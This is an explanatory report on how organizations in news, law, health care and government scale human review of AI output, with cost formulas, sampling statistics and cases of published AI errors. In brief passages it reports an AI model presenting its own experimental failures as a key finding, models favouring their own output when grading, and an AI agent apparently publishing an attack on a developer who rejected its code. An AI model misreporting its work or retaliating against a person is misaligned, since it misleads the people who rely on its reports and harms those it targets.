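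If DeeperDive writes its summaries when a reader asks for them, no reporter can check them first. The company would not be following a rule that a person must check everything, so the protest isn't evidence that such a rule fails. The protest does show that reporters may have little control over text that appears beside their names, since they could remove their bylines from their own stories but couldn't remove the chatbot from the page.

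Supporters of the rule can accept all of this and conclude that organizations should give reviewers more time and authority rather than stop reviewing. Yu and colleagues likewise want organizations to pay for verification, and they want accountability to extend to those who require staff to use AI, configure the tools and set the conditions of review. Scroll, a news site in India, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff must review, according to the Reuters Institute. Barrett gave AP's journalists some authority in 2023 by telling them not to use material if they had any doubt about its authenticity. AP has also begun to publicly credit people who build its tools. According to News Machines, when reporters used AI to search more than 100 podcasts featuring Kash Patel, President Trump's choice to run the FBI, the published story named the tool's developer as well as its three writers.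 Such credit doesn't assign blame, but it lets readers see who else contributed to the work.

This reply works best where the person responsible for a text also controls it. A Florida lawyer decides whether to use AI, can look up every case and can refuse to sign. People who represent themselves also control what they file, but many have no legal training, and some can't afford the research services that lawyers use. They are also caught most often. By June 2026 a public database listed 1,058 American cases involving misuse of AI in court filings, and according to UNC Law Library, about 60% involved people without a lawyer. The reply is weaker in newsrooms, where managers decide how many articles an editor must approve in a shift. Allowing enough time for a proper check may also cancel out what AI saved.

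### Errors that a careful reviewer can still miss

More time for checking wouldn't catch every error, because some leave no sign in the text. Yu and colleagues asked three AI systems a question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had a link to the investigation. A journalist checking an answer that lacked the figures could confirm every statement in it and still not learn that the figures existed.

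A reviewer could find other omissions by comparing the text with its source, but not as fast as AI can produce new versions. Yu and colleagues had AI models rewrite 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The rewrites kept the main idea of each article but only about 75% of the details the researchers considered essential. Explicitly telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that share by only about five percentage points. An editor could compare five versions with the original, but a manager at a German broadcaster doubted that journalists could read everything if there were "a thousand versions". The researchers argue that approving the original article shouldn't count as editorial control over all its versions, which is directly relevant to the EU exemption.

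Bias in translation is hard to see for a different reason. CNTI gives the example of tools that assume doctors are men and nurses are women. English nouns for these jobs usually don't indicate gender, while Spanish ones often do, so a tool that translates AP's stories has to choose a gender. An editor who sees one unnamed doctor become a man has little reason to object. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that nobody can detect such a pattern in one text, but that it shows up across 10,000. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, recommends looking for patterns across many outputs as well as checking individual ones. He expects newsrooms to need this more as AI does more of their work.

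## Rules that vary the check by ease of verification and cost of error

Staff who must check everything spend much of their checking time on errors that would do little harm. An editor who has to approve 40 suggested headlines in a shift has less time to check the AI-written account of a fraud trial. A tiered rule bases the amount of checking on how easy the output is to verify and how much harm an error could do. Staff might accept a suggested synonym after a glance, compare a translation with the original line by line, and write legal advice themselves.

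A tiered rule can still reserve a task for people when no practical check would catch enough errors. The task could move to a lower tier if the tool or the check improved. The bans on AI-written opinion pieces exist for a different reason.

### NPR's test for a good task

NPR's ethics handbook recommends text generators for some tasks that are "hard to do but easy to verify". Delegating a task that is hard to do by hand saves a lot of time, and an easy check doesn't use that time up. A reporter with a spreadsheet of 500 school budgets could use a tool to flag schools with unusual spending, then look up each flagged school.

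NPR has changed its examples. What appears to be the earlier version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, lists finding patterns in statistics and finding synonyms. The wording that OpenNews quotes replaces both with helping to identify key themes in large documents. A writer can judge a synonym at once, and a reporter can recalculate a statistical pattern. A list of themes is only partly verifiable, because a reporter can confirm the themes on it but can't see which ones are missing.

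NPR warned staff that a text generator "may well miss important aspects of a story", so the newer example passes the first half of the test more clearly than the second. It is safest when the list of themes only helps a reporter decide where to start reading.

In the earlier version, staff also needed approval from the managing editor for standards and practices before using the tools in editorial work, even for easy tasks. The test identifies tasks that suit a text generator, but it leaves out stakes, so it doesn't cover a task that is hard to verify but would do little harm if it went wrong.

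### Lawyers and the Asahi Shimbun

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of professional conduct for lawyers and opinions on how to apply them. Under its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the amount of review a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who asks the tool for possible witness questions can ignore the bad ones, but a lawyer who asks for precedents has to look them up.

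The opinion also bars lawyers from leaving work that needs their professional judgment, such as advising a client, to the tool alone. This is looser than a ban on using the tool for such work, because a lawyer may start from an AI draft but must personally decide whether the advice is right.

The ABA doesn't say how much checking each task needs, so every lawyer or firm has to set its own tiers. It does suggest that less checking may be enough for discrete tasks such as generating ideas, for tools built for legal work, and for tools that have proved accurate on a sample of contracts. Mississippi's bar copied the passage on legal tools into its own opinion, and a critique in the National Law Review calls that guidance "wrong".

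The November 1, 2026 guidelines of the Asahi Shimbun, a Japanese national newspaper, divide AI use into tiers called support, organizing and generation, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), an article with the byline "AIbot". Support covers work such as gathering material, transcribing and helping with proofreading. The other two tiers cover output that goes into articles. In organizing, AI puts existing information in order. In generation, it contributes heavily to the wording, data or structure, and the newspaper explains this to readers. Asahi's staff already start from an AI draft for some routine items, such as notices and records.

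These classes measure how much the AI contributes, which is only loosely related to how much harm an error would do. A wrong figure in a transcript (support) could end up in a story about a company's debts, while an error in an AI-drafted notice (generation) might only misstate a library's opening hours. The classes also affect what Asahi tells its readers more than how carefully its journalists check, because journalists have the same duty to confirm facts in all three.

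Asahi has a separate procedure for features that show AI answers directly to readers. The company examines each feature before launch, labels it as AI and prepares a response in case something goes wrong. *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from the American journalism institute Poynter, likewise allows a newsroom to publish chatbot answers that nobody has reviewed if the tool has clear safeguards and verified training material and editors monitor it regularly. No journalist could read every answer before a reader does, so both organizations check the feature instead of each answer.

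### Tiers in British health care and Canadian government

Doctors in England increasingly use "AI scribes", officially called ambient voice technology, which record a consultation and write the notes. On July 29, 2026, the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) to clarify which of these products count as medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter to health service managers, summarizes the result. Some products meant only to transcribe and summarize conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Products meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or to carry out clinical actions automatically, are medical devices and must meet the legal requirements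 for them.

Clinicians must still check what lower-tier scribes produce. NHS England holds users responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for a patient's care. Its more detailed *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* adds regular audits of clinical notes and tells hospitals to gather their own monitoring data instead of depending on the manufacturer's. In the higher tier, a regulator also scrutinizes the product, in addition to the clinician's check of each note.

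Summarizing has moved between these tiers. The health technology site HTN quotes earlier guidance under which a tool that summarized "likely would qualify as a medical device". A missed symptom is as dangerous as it was before the change, but the change makes it easier for hospitals to adopt simple scribes, and a clinician who was in the room is well placed to correct the notes.

But according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians points out that the classification depends heavily on the purpose a manufacturer states. Two similar products could fall into different tiers because their makers market them differently, even if doctors use both in the same way.

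Canada's federal government treats automated systems differently depending on whether they are used in decisions about people. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make decisions affecting the public or help officials make them. Government slides posted by NAPPO, a North American plant-health organization, describe the directive as mandatory and as requiring an assessment of each system's risks and impact. Other uses of text generators are covered by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (2024), which is guidance. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) tells departments to familiarize themselves with both documents before they adopt AI. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), a web page dated October 2, also covers the two subjects separately.

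An official who asks a chatbot to shorten an internal memo would need to follow only the guide. The directive probably applies to a system that summarizes permit applications for the officer who approves or refuses them, because the summary supports a decision. Canada assigns the same task to different tiers according to how people use the result. This answers part of the RCP's complaint, since a manufacturer's label wouldn't be enough to determine the tier.

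Only the ABA explicitly ties the amount of checking to the task. Asahi's classes mainly determine disclosure, the British line determines which products the regulator examines, and the Canadian line determines when a department must assess a system. NPR names only one tier, the tasks that suit a text generator, and leaves its staff to infer the rest.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple cost comparison shows when an organization should do a task by hand, delegate it without a check, or delegate it with one. Let h be the cost of doing the task by hand, g the cost of generating the output, v the cost of checking it and r the cost of repairing an error that the check finds. The machine's error rate is p, the person's is q, the catch rate is d, and every escaped error causes a loss L. The expected cost of each option is then:

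- By hand: h + qL
- Delegated without a check: g + pL
- Delegated with a check: g + v + pdr + p(1 − d)L

In the last line, pd is the share of outputs with an error that the check finds, and p(1 − d) is the share with an error that it misses.

Compared with no check, checking avoids an expected loss of pdL and costs v + pdr. It therefore pays when

v < pd(L − r)

The right-hand side is the most a check is worth. It grows with the error rate, the catch rate and the stakes, and is zero if the check catches no errors.

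These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from any organization. The unit is one minute of staff time. The task takes 60 minutes by hand (h = 60) and 1 minute to delegate (g = 1). The machine makes an error in 10% of outputs and the person in 2%, and a repair takes 10 minutes. An easy check takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a hard one takes 50 minutes and catches 50%. A loss of 500 is about one working day, and a loss of 50,000 is about five months of one person's work.

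| Check and loss | By hand | Delegated, no check | Delegated, with check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy check, L = 500 | 70 | 51 | 16.9 | With check |
| Hard check, L = 500 | 70 | 51 | 76.5 | No check |
| Easy check, L = 50,000 | 1,060 | 5,001 | 511.9 | With check |
| Hard check, L = 50,000 | 1,060 | 5,001 | 2,551.5 | By hand |

When the check is easy, delegating with a check is the cheapest option for any loss above about 121. NPR's test therefore works for these tasks even though it doesn't account for stakes. When the check is hard, the choice between delegating without a check and not delegating depends on the stakes.

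With these numbers, delegating the hard task and checking the result is never the cheapest option. The check is worth adding only once the loss exceeds 1,010, but doing the work by hand is already cheapest from about 738. Requiring a person to check everything would waste the reviewer's time on low-stakes work and, because the check is poor, let too many errors through on high-stakes work.

When the stakes are very high, the time spent hardly matters, and the better option is the one that lets fewer errors reach the reader or client. Delegation with a check is better only if p(1 − d) is less than q, which here requires a catch rate above 80%. Of the two checks, only the easy one exceeds that threshold.

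The same arithmetic helps an editor who can't check everything and has no time to redo any of it by hand. A minute spent on the easy check prevents a loss of about 4.4 when L is 500, while a minute spent on the hard check prevents about 50 when L is 50,000. She should therefore do the hard check first, even though it is slower and less reliable.

### Nine tasks compared

*The New York Times* has told its staff in training materials, described by the technology site eWeek, that they may use AI to write headlines, summarize articles, suggest edits and draft interview questions. The American public broadcaster PBS covers research in its *Guidance Memo Generative AI*, which treats AI output as third-party material that producers have to vet. Under PBS's standards, producers should know the source of every fact they assert and why that source is reliable.

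None of these organizations rates tasks for ease of checking or for stakes, so the second and third columns below are estimates.

| Task | Ease of checking | Harm from an error | What the policies require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | Easy for one passage, slow for a whole recording | Low in notes, high in a published quote | Asahi classes it as support; Coda requires reporters to compare published quotes with the recording |
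| Suggesting headlines | Easy for someone who knows the story | Usually low | *The New York Times* allows it; AP requires a journalist's review |
| Drafting routine notices | Easy, because there are few facts | Usually low | Asahi allows AI drafts and tells readers when AI contributes heavily |
| Translating stories | Moderate, and only for someone fluent in both languages | Medium | AP requires review; in its 2024 trial, translation staff edited the text |
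| Summarizing long documents | Hard, because omissions leave no trace | Depends on the use | NPR recommends AI for finding themes; AP requires review |
| Background research | Easy for each claim, hard for what is missing | Medium to high | PBS requires a reliable source for every fact |
| Writing notes of medical consultations | Moderate for the clinician who was there | High | NHS England requires the user's approval before anyone relies on the notes |
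| Citing cases in court | Easy to confirm that a case exists, slower to confirm what it decided | High | Florida requires the signer to vouch that cases exist and are accurately cited |
| Giving legal advice | Hard, because it takes legal judgment | High | The ABA forbids leaving it to the tool alone |

The strictest limit in the table applies to legal advice, which is hard to check and dangerous to get wrong, as the cost comparison would suggest. Further up the table, the rules differ less than the tasks do. AP's headlines and England's medical notes both need a person's approval, though a missing allergy can do far more harm than a bad headline. "Review" could mean reading the text once or comparing every line with the source, and the rules rarely specify which. A newsroom or hospital that wants different levels of review for different tasks has to set them in its own procedures.

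### Summaries

A reader can check a summary's statements against the relevant pages, but finding its omissions means reading the whole source.

Suppose half of the faulty summaries contain a misstatement and the other half an omission. A ten-minute check of the summary's statements finds 90% of the misstatements and none of the omissions, or 45% of all errors. Reading the whole source takes 50 minutes and finds 90% of both kinds. With the other numbers unchanged, the quick check is the cheapest option at a loss of 500, with an expected cost of about 39. At a loss of 50,000, its expected cost is about 2,761, compared with about 552 for reading the source. The full reading becomes the better check once the loss exceeds about 900.

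It makes little sense to put all summaries in a single tier. A reporter deciding whether a report deserves a closer look can use a summary after a quick check. If the newspaper will publish the summary as an account of the report, someone should read the report. Generating, checking and repairing the summary then takes about 52 minutes on average, compared with 60 for writing it by hand, so the tool saves little time.

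Medical notes are easier to check because the clinician heard the conversation and can spot an omission from memory, provided they check while it is fresh. NHS England warns that a tool might record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis, or leave gaps in the record. It suggests that buyers ask whether users can still read the transcript after the tool has written its summary, and how long the supplier keeps the audio. A hospital that keeps neither the transcript nor the audio can't investigate an omission found a month later.

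### Quotations

Quoting a source seems like an ideal task to delegate with a check, because a reporter can compare the quotation with the recording in a minute or two and be almost certain whether it is right. A false quotation can do severe harm, since it attributes to a real person words they never said.

But a check this easy is only useful if people do it every time. Suppose a tool extracts 1,000 quotes, 100 of them wrong, and comparing a quote with the recording catches 99% of errors. If reporters check every quote, one false quote gets through. If they skip one quote in ten, about 11 get through. A reporter in a hurry can easily skip a check that nearly always confirms the quote. This is a practical argument for banning the use of AI to extract quotes, as Ars Technica does.

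Extraction also fails the first half of NPR's test, because copying a quote isn't hard. To check an extracted quote, the reporter has to find the passage in the transcript, and by then could paste it into the story. Finding the passage is the hard part, especially in many hours of audio, and AP's reporters delegated it when they searched the Kash Patel podcasts. A newsroom can have a text generator point to the minute where someone discussed a subject, and have the reporter listen and write down the words.

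This suggests applying tiers to steps instead of whole tasks. The search gets a light check because a wrong result wastes only a few minutes, although a missed passage may still go unnoticed. The reporter handles the wording of the quote.

### Unknown numbers and losses to other people

The cost comparison requires an error rate, a catch rate and a loss, and few organizations know any of them. The catch rate is probably the most dangerous to guess. In the example with the easy check and a loss of 50,000, delegation with a check costs 511.9 if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, but 2,011.6 if she catches 60%, which is almost twice the cost of doing the work by hand. An organization that overrates its reviewers will therefore put dangerous tasks in too low a tier, and it won't see the mistake in its records because the errors its reviewers miss don't appear there.

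A task can also change tier after someone has checked the output. A reporter may skim a rough transcript because it is only for background, and a colleague may quote from it a week later. NHS England warns that the tools can change too, because scribes built on language models may gain new functions unintentionally and users can instruct them to go beyond their intended purpose, for example by suggesting a diagnosis. Hospitals need a process for reviewing such changes. A newsroom could similarly require anyone who puts old AI material to a more serious use to check it again.

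The loss from an error also depends on whose losses the organization counts. Suppose the true loss on the hard task is 50,000, but the organization bears only 500 and a client bears the rest. Counting only its own losses, the organization expects a cost of 51 if it delegates without a check and 70 if it does the work by hand, so delegating saves it 19. When the client's loss is included, that choice raises the expected cost from 1,060 to 5,001. A firm can make this choice even if its calculations are correct, which is a reason for courts and regulators to set some of the tiers themselves. Florida's penalties for invented citations, for example, shift part of the client's loss to the lawyer who decides how much to check.

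## Rules that relax the check after testing

An organization that has measured how often a tool makes mistakes can stop checking everything the tool writes. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 gives the example of a lawyer who wants a text generator to summarize a large number of long contracts. If she first checks its summaries of a few contracts against the originals and finds them accurate, then under the opinion she may not need to read all the remaining contracts herself.

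Full review takes as much time for a tool that errs once in a thousand outputs as for one that errs once in ten. With a loss of 500, the easy check from the earlier cost comparison takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below about 2.3%. Law firms already relax their checks on people when a partner reads all of a new associate's memos at first and fewer after a good year.

### Objections to the contract example

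The ABA's example leaves out much of what a careful lawyer would need to know, according to National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026), including whether the tested contracts resemble the rest, how risky the matter is and the consequences of a missed clause. The tool may also change between the test and the real work, since a vendor can replace the model or the software that reads the documents, or change a setting. The ABA itself calls these tools "a rapidly moving target".

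The National Law Review article also criticizes the ABA's suggestion that a lawyer's past experience with a tool may justify less review. A lawyer who has never seen a tool invent a case could then check its citations less carefully and file a fake one. The ABA's own opinion cites a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

A better-designed test can meet most of these objections. The lawyer can test a random sample of the contracts she has to review, so that the sample resembles the rest. She can keep the same model, prompt and settings for the whole job, and test again if any of them changes. She can also test more contracts when more is at stake, and read all of them when one missed clause could ruin the client. The National Law Review article proposes a similar approach, in which testing on a subset would be acceptable for limited triage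 or a first pass, but any further reliance should rest on a recent test of the actual tool and documents, adjusted to the risk.

Even a small random test will usually expose a bad tool. If 17% of a tool's answers were wrong, a random 20 of them would include at least one wrong answer 98% of the time. The lawyer's past experience doesn't offer this protection, because she didn't choose those answers at random and may not have checked them, so the critique of that part of the opinion stands. The contract example is easier to defend, but the ABA doesn't say how many contracts to test, and the chance of catching errors depends heavily on that number.

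### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of a tool's outputs contain an error, and each output is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation for samples larger than about 30.

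A random sample of 300 outputs with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, only about 5% of samples that size would contain no errors. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 outputs with no errors. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the sample size, so an organization that finds one error needs a total sample of about 475 outputs to support "below 1%".

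Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the rest are sound. If the lawyer has 400 contracts and finds no errors in 20 summaries, more than 50 of the other 380 could still be faulty. To show that fewer than 1% of the 400 are faulty, she would have to check 211 without finding an error, which would save her less than half of the checking.

The number of outputs an organization should test depends on the stakes. In the notation of the cost comparison, a check stops paying for itself when pd, the share of outputs in which it finds an error, falls below v/(L − r). A clean sample shows that pd is below about 3/n. The organization can therefore drop the check after about

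n = 3(L − r)/v

clean outputs. With a 10-minute check and a 10-minute repair, that is 147 outputs when an error costs 500, and about 15,000 when it costs 50,000. Checking 15,000 outputs would take one person about 15 months.

A newspaper that already reviews everything can collect test results as it works, if its editors record what they find, but a small law firm may never see 15,000 similar contracts. For most high-stakes work, then, testing can help a firm choose between tools but can't justify using a tool's output without checking it.

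### When a clean sample misleads

The bound applies only to the version someone tested. A newsroom that found no errors in 3,000 answers in May knows little about the model its vendor installs in June. The new model may well be better on average but still fail on tasks the old one handled. Repeating even a 300-output test takes 50 hours at 10 minutes per output, so frequent updates can use up much of the time testing was supposed to save.

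A random sample can also contain too few of the documents that matter most. If 5% of a firm's contracts have handwritten amendments, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. If all 300 summaries are correct, the firm can say that the overall error rate is below 1%, but only that the rate for amended contracts is below about 18%. It would do better to sample the amended contracts separately. If amended contracts start arriving only after the test, the firm has no estimate for them.

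People who test a tool can miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors, 300 apparently clean outputs support only the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%. If they catch half, the limit rises to 2%. This matters for the formula above because a reviewer who catches almost nothing will also produce a long run of clean results. An organization can use the formula to decide when a check is no longer worth its cost, but not whether the tool is safe.

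Checking with software makes large samples practical, but the software also makes mistakes. Axios has been testing whether Axiomizer, its in-house editing tool, can check facts. Eileen O'Reilly told CJR that the tool misses some errors and sometimes flags correct statements as wrong. Missed errors would make a text generator seem more accurate than it is, and false alarms would make it seem less accurate until a person reviewed them.

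The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster. Suppose a lawyer tests ten contracts from each of 30 suppliers, and the tool reads each supplier's format either correctly every time or wrongly every time. She has checked 300 summaries but only 30 formats, so the tool could still be failing on nearly 10% of the firm's suppliers. Errors can also cluster in time. If a government changes the rules for a benefit and a chatbot keeps using the old page, every answer about that benefit will be wrong until someone notices, and a sample taken before the change will contain none of those errors.

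### Sampling in document review for lawsuits

Lawyers have relied on sampling since well before ChatGPT. In an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other the relevant documents it holds, and a large company may have millions of emails to sort. In technology-assisted review, people mark a small set of documents as relevant or not, and an algorithm uses those judgments to classify the rest. The documents it classifies as not relevant form the "null set". Reading them all would cancel the time saved, so lawyers read a random sample to estimate "elusion", the share of the null set that is actually relevant. The plaintiffs in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* proposed such a sample to test the other side's search. Courts have ordered elusion tests even for ordinary keyword searches.

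Bauer (2018), in the *Richmond Journal of Law and Technology*, writes that courts used to assume manual review was accurate and deferred to lawyers' professional judgment unless the other side could show a deficiency. When lawyers began using software for review, they were asked for statistical proof of its accuracy, and at least one court then proposed the same proof for manual review. Testing both is fair, since manual review also misses documents and nobody knows how many without checking a sample.

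The choice of what to sample can greatly change the result. *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical collection of five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant, and a sample of the four million unread documents suggests that another 80,000 are relevant. Recall, the share of relevant documents that the process found, then seems to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But that figure assumes the reviewers' decisions were correct. In the example, samples of those decisions show that the reviewers also rejected more than 200,000 relevant documents, and recall falls to well under half.

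Maura Grossman, the special master (a specialist appointed to help the judge) in an antitrust case over chicken prices, wrote an order that called for sampling the reviewers' decisions as well as the unread documents. Under the order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), the parties had to try to agree on recall and on how to validate the results, and to take any dispute to her. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, Grossman (2021) noted that no recognized body certified review tools or methods of validating them, and that people still disagreed about what counted as an acceptable result.

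Document review is a good precedent for sorting and searching, but a weaker one for text that people will read. A reviewer can quickly decide whether an email is relevant, but checking a summary for omissions requires reading the source. Courts also ask for a reasonable search, not a perfect one. Unlike a newspaper's readers, the opposing side has both the motive and the legal means to challenge a bad sample.

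### Chatbots that answer readers directly

Some newsrooms let chatbots answer readers without an editor seeing each reply. Martin Schori told CJR that readers of *Aftonbladet* "just use" its chatbot "because it works." He inferred that they were satisfied enough from the lack of emails about it after seven or eight million answers.

If readers reported every error, zero complaints in seven million answers would put the error rate below one in two million, by the rule of three. But readers have to notice an error before they can complain about it, and people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't already know. Suppose 1% of the answers were wrong, readers noticed one wrong answer in a hundred, and one in a thousand of those who noticed sent an email. *Aftonbladet* would have published 70,000 wrong answers and could expect 0.7 emails about them, with about a 50% chance of receiving none.

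Researchers in other fields are also cautious about treating a lack of reports as a lack of problems. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary, which means a lot if 99% of residents answered and little if 10% did. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise drug companies not to use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The guidance favors applying the rule of three to the patients studied. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. *Aftonbladet* has a large number of answers, but relying on people to write in is not a thorough way to look for errors in them.

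Factchequeado, a fact-checking organization for Spanish speakers in the United States, has a chatbot called Chat Migrante that draws only on selected official sources and the organization's own journalism. According to the Reuters Institute, Factchequeado negotiated regular automated tests with the company that built the chatbot and also carries out its own evaluations every two weeks. Limiting the sources makes testing easier because evaluators can compare answers with a known set of documents. It also reduces the kinds of errors that can occur, though the chatbot can still misread a source or rely on an outdated one.

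The protection a fortnightly evaluation gives depends on how many answers it covers, which the Reuters Institute doesn't report. If evaluators read 100 random answers, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one example of a new fault that affects 1% of answers. A fault that appears just after an evaluation can mislead people for two weeks before the next one, and a migrant could miss a legal deadline in that time.

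Other newsrooms have written down conditions for releasing such tools. Poynter's template allows unreviewed chatbot answers if they are regularly monitored. It also commits the newsroom to testing its AI features for fairness and accuracy and to building them so that staff can turn them off or bypass them. A newsroom that adopts the template still has to decide how many answers to test and how many errors would make it switch the chatbot off. Without those numbers, a chatbot could count as "regularly monitored" even if an editor only tried a few questions.

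At Reuters, a committee chaired by the editor in chief meets monthly to test whether the AI tools staff are using or building meet the agency's standards. Jane Barrett, Reuters' head of product, told CJR that the committee gives feedback before it approves a tool and that Reuters can always hit "the kill switch". *The Wall Street Journal* aims to revisit its AI policies every six months or after a big technological shift. Reviewing a tested tool after a change is more useful than reviewing it on a fixed date, because the change makes the old test results unreliable.

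### Testing tools on an organization's own work

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for an organization's own tests. Hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from jobs across the American economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, decided to test models on its own work.

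In October 2026, the first round of the expanded test gave six models 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five task areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

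*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch graded models' outputs against the same requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their outputs if a person had submitted it. A model can therefore meet about two-thirds of the requirements on average and still have an error rate of 100%, if every unacceptable output counts as an error.

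Some of the faults would have been easy to miss. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the write-up might have believed it. But Fable 5.1's cluttered graph was obvious to anyone who looked at it.

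Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, so a manager choosing by the index would have had no reason to prefer either.

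Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so an organization that let a model grade its own test would probably get too favorable a result. Grading by hand avoids this problem but is slow, which is one reason such tests stay small.

A single unacceptable report in a test of 11 tasks is a good reason to keep checking a model's work. Completing all 11 perfectly would not be enough to show that the model is ready, because its error rate on similar work could still be as high as 24%.

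Epoch has nevertheless relaxed its rule for one job. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would be worrying for a contract summary, but it is good enough for a simple chart if a colleague can see at a glance that a chart is bad and ask for another.

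## Newsroom failures and the rules they broke

Many newsrooms that have published AI errors already had a rule that should have prevented them. Some had banned the use of AI that led to the error, and others allowed it if a journalist checked the result. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mistakes and scandals kept by a British trade publication, covers cases from January 2023 to October 2026 and often quotes the outlet's own correction or editor's note.

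The table compares eight recent cases, most of them from that list. In each, a real writer used AI and false material reached readers.

| Case | Task given to AI | Did the rules allow it? | Check due | Why the error got through | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times*, April 2026 | Find a politician's recent remarks | Unclear | Compare the quote with the speech | The reporter didn't compare them | A reader |
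| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Extract quotes from a blog post | Publishing unlabeled AI text was banned | Compare the quotes with the post | The reporter didn't compare them | The man misquoted |
| *Wisconsin State Journal*, July 2025 | Help with a news report | Disputed | Confirm that the source exists | Unclear | Unclear |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list, May 2025 | Recommend books | No | Look up the titles | The writer skipped the check and the paper didn't review the section | A book podcaster |
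| *The Future of Truth* (a book), May 2026 | Organize research, summarize documents, refine language | Unclear, but the author disclosed it | Compare quotes with their sources | Editing caught obvious errors but missed plausible ones | A *New York Times* reporter |
| *Berlingske*, May 2026 | Summarize quotes from an earlier article | Summaries yes, article text no | Have a journalist work through the output | Nobody did so properly | Unclear |
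| *Politiken*, May 2025 | Write a fact box | Yes, but with a different tool | Check the facts and approve the text | Nobody checked the facts | Unclear |
| Peter Vandermeersch's blog, 2026 | Summarize reports | He published it himself | Compare quotes with the reports | He trusted the summaries | A journalist at a newspaper he once edited |

### Summaries that became quotes

On April 14, 2026, *The New York Times* falsely quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" and saying they should resign that night. A *Times* spokesperson told Cyca (*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, 2026) that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of his comments that looked like transcribed quotes.

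The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said voters should be able to petition to remove a member of Parliament who switches parties. The false quote therefore misstated his proposal as well as his words.

It isn't clear whether the paper's rules allowed this use. Its policy says any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors must review the result. A reporter who asks AI to find a quote doesn't yet have a vetted fact to start from. The spokesperson declined to tell Cyca whether articles may contain AI text if someone has checked it. The editors' note, reproduced by Willison (2026), blames the reporter for the missed check, although the policy also required editors to check.

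Checking the quote would have been easy, since the tool had linked to the video. A reader named Iris looked up Poilievre's March speeches the day after publication, couldn't find the quote and asked the reporter about it on the social network Bluesky. The *Times* corrected the article 16 days later, and its spokesperson explained that the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. By the time of the correction, the quote had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

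On February 13, 2026, Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer who had rejected code from an AI agent and then found that the agent had apparently published an attack on him. The reporter had set out to collect exact quotes, but the story attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Shambaugh pointed this out there, and the site took the story down that day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

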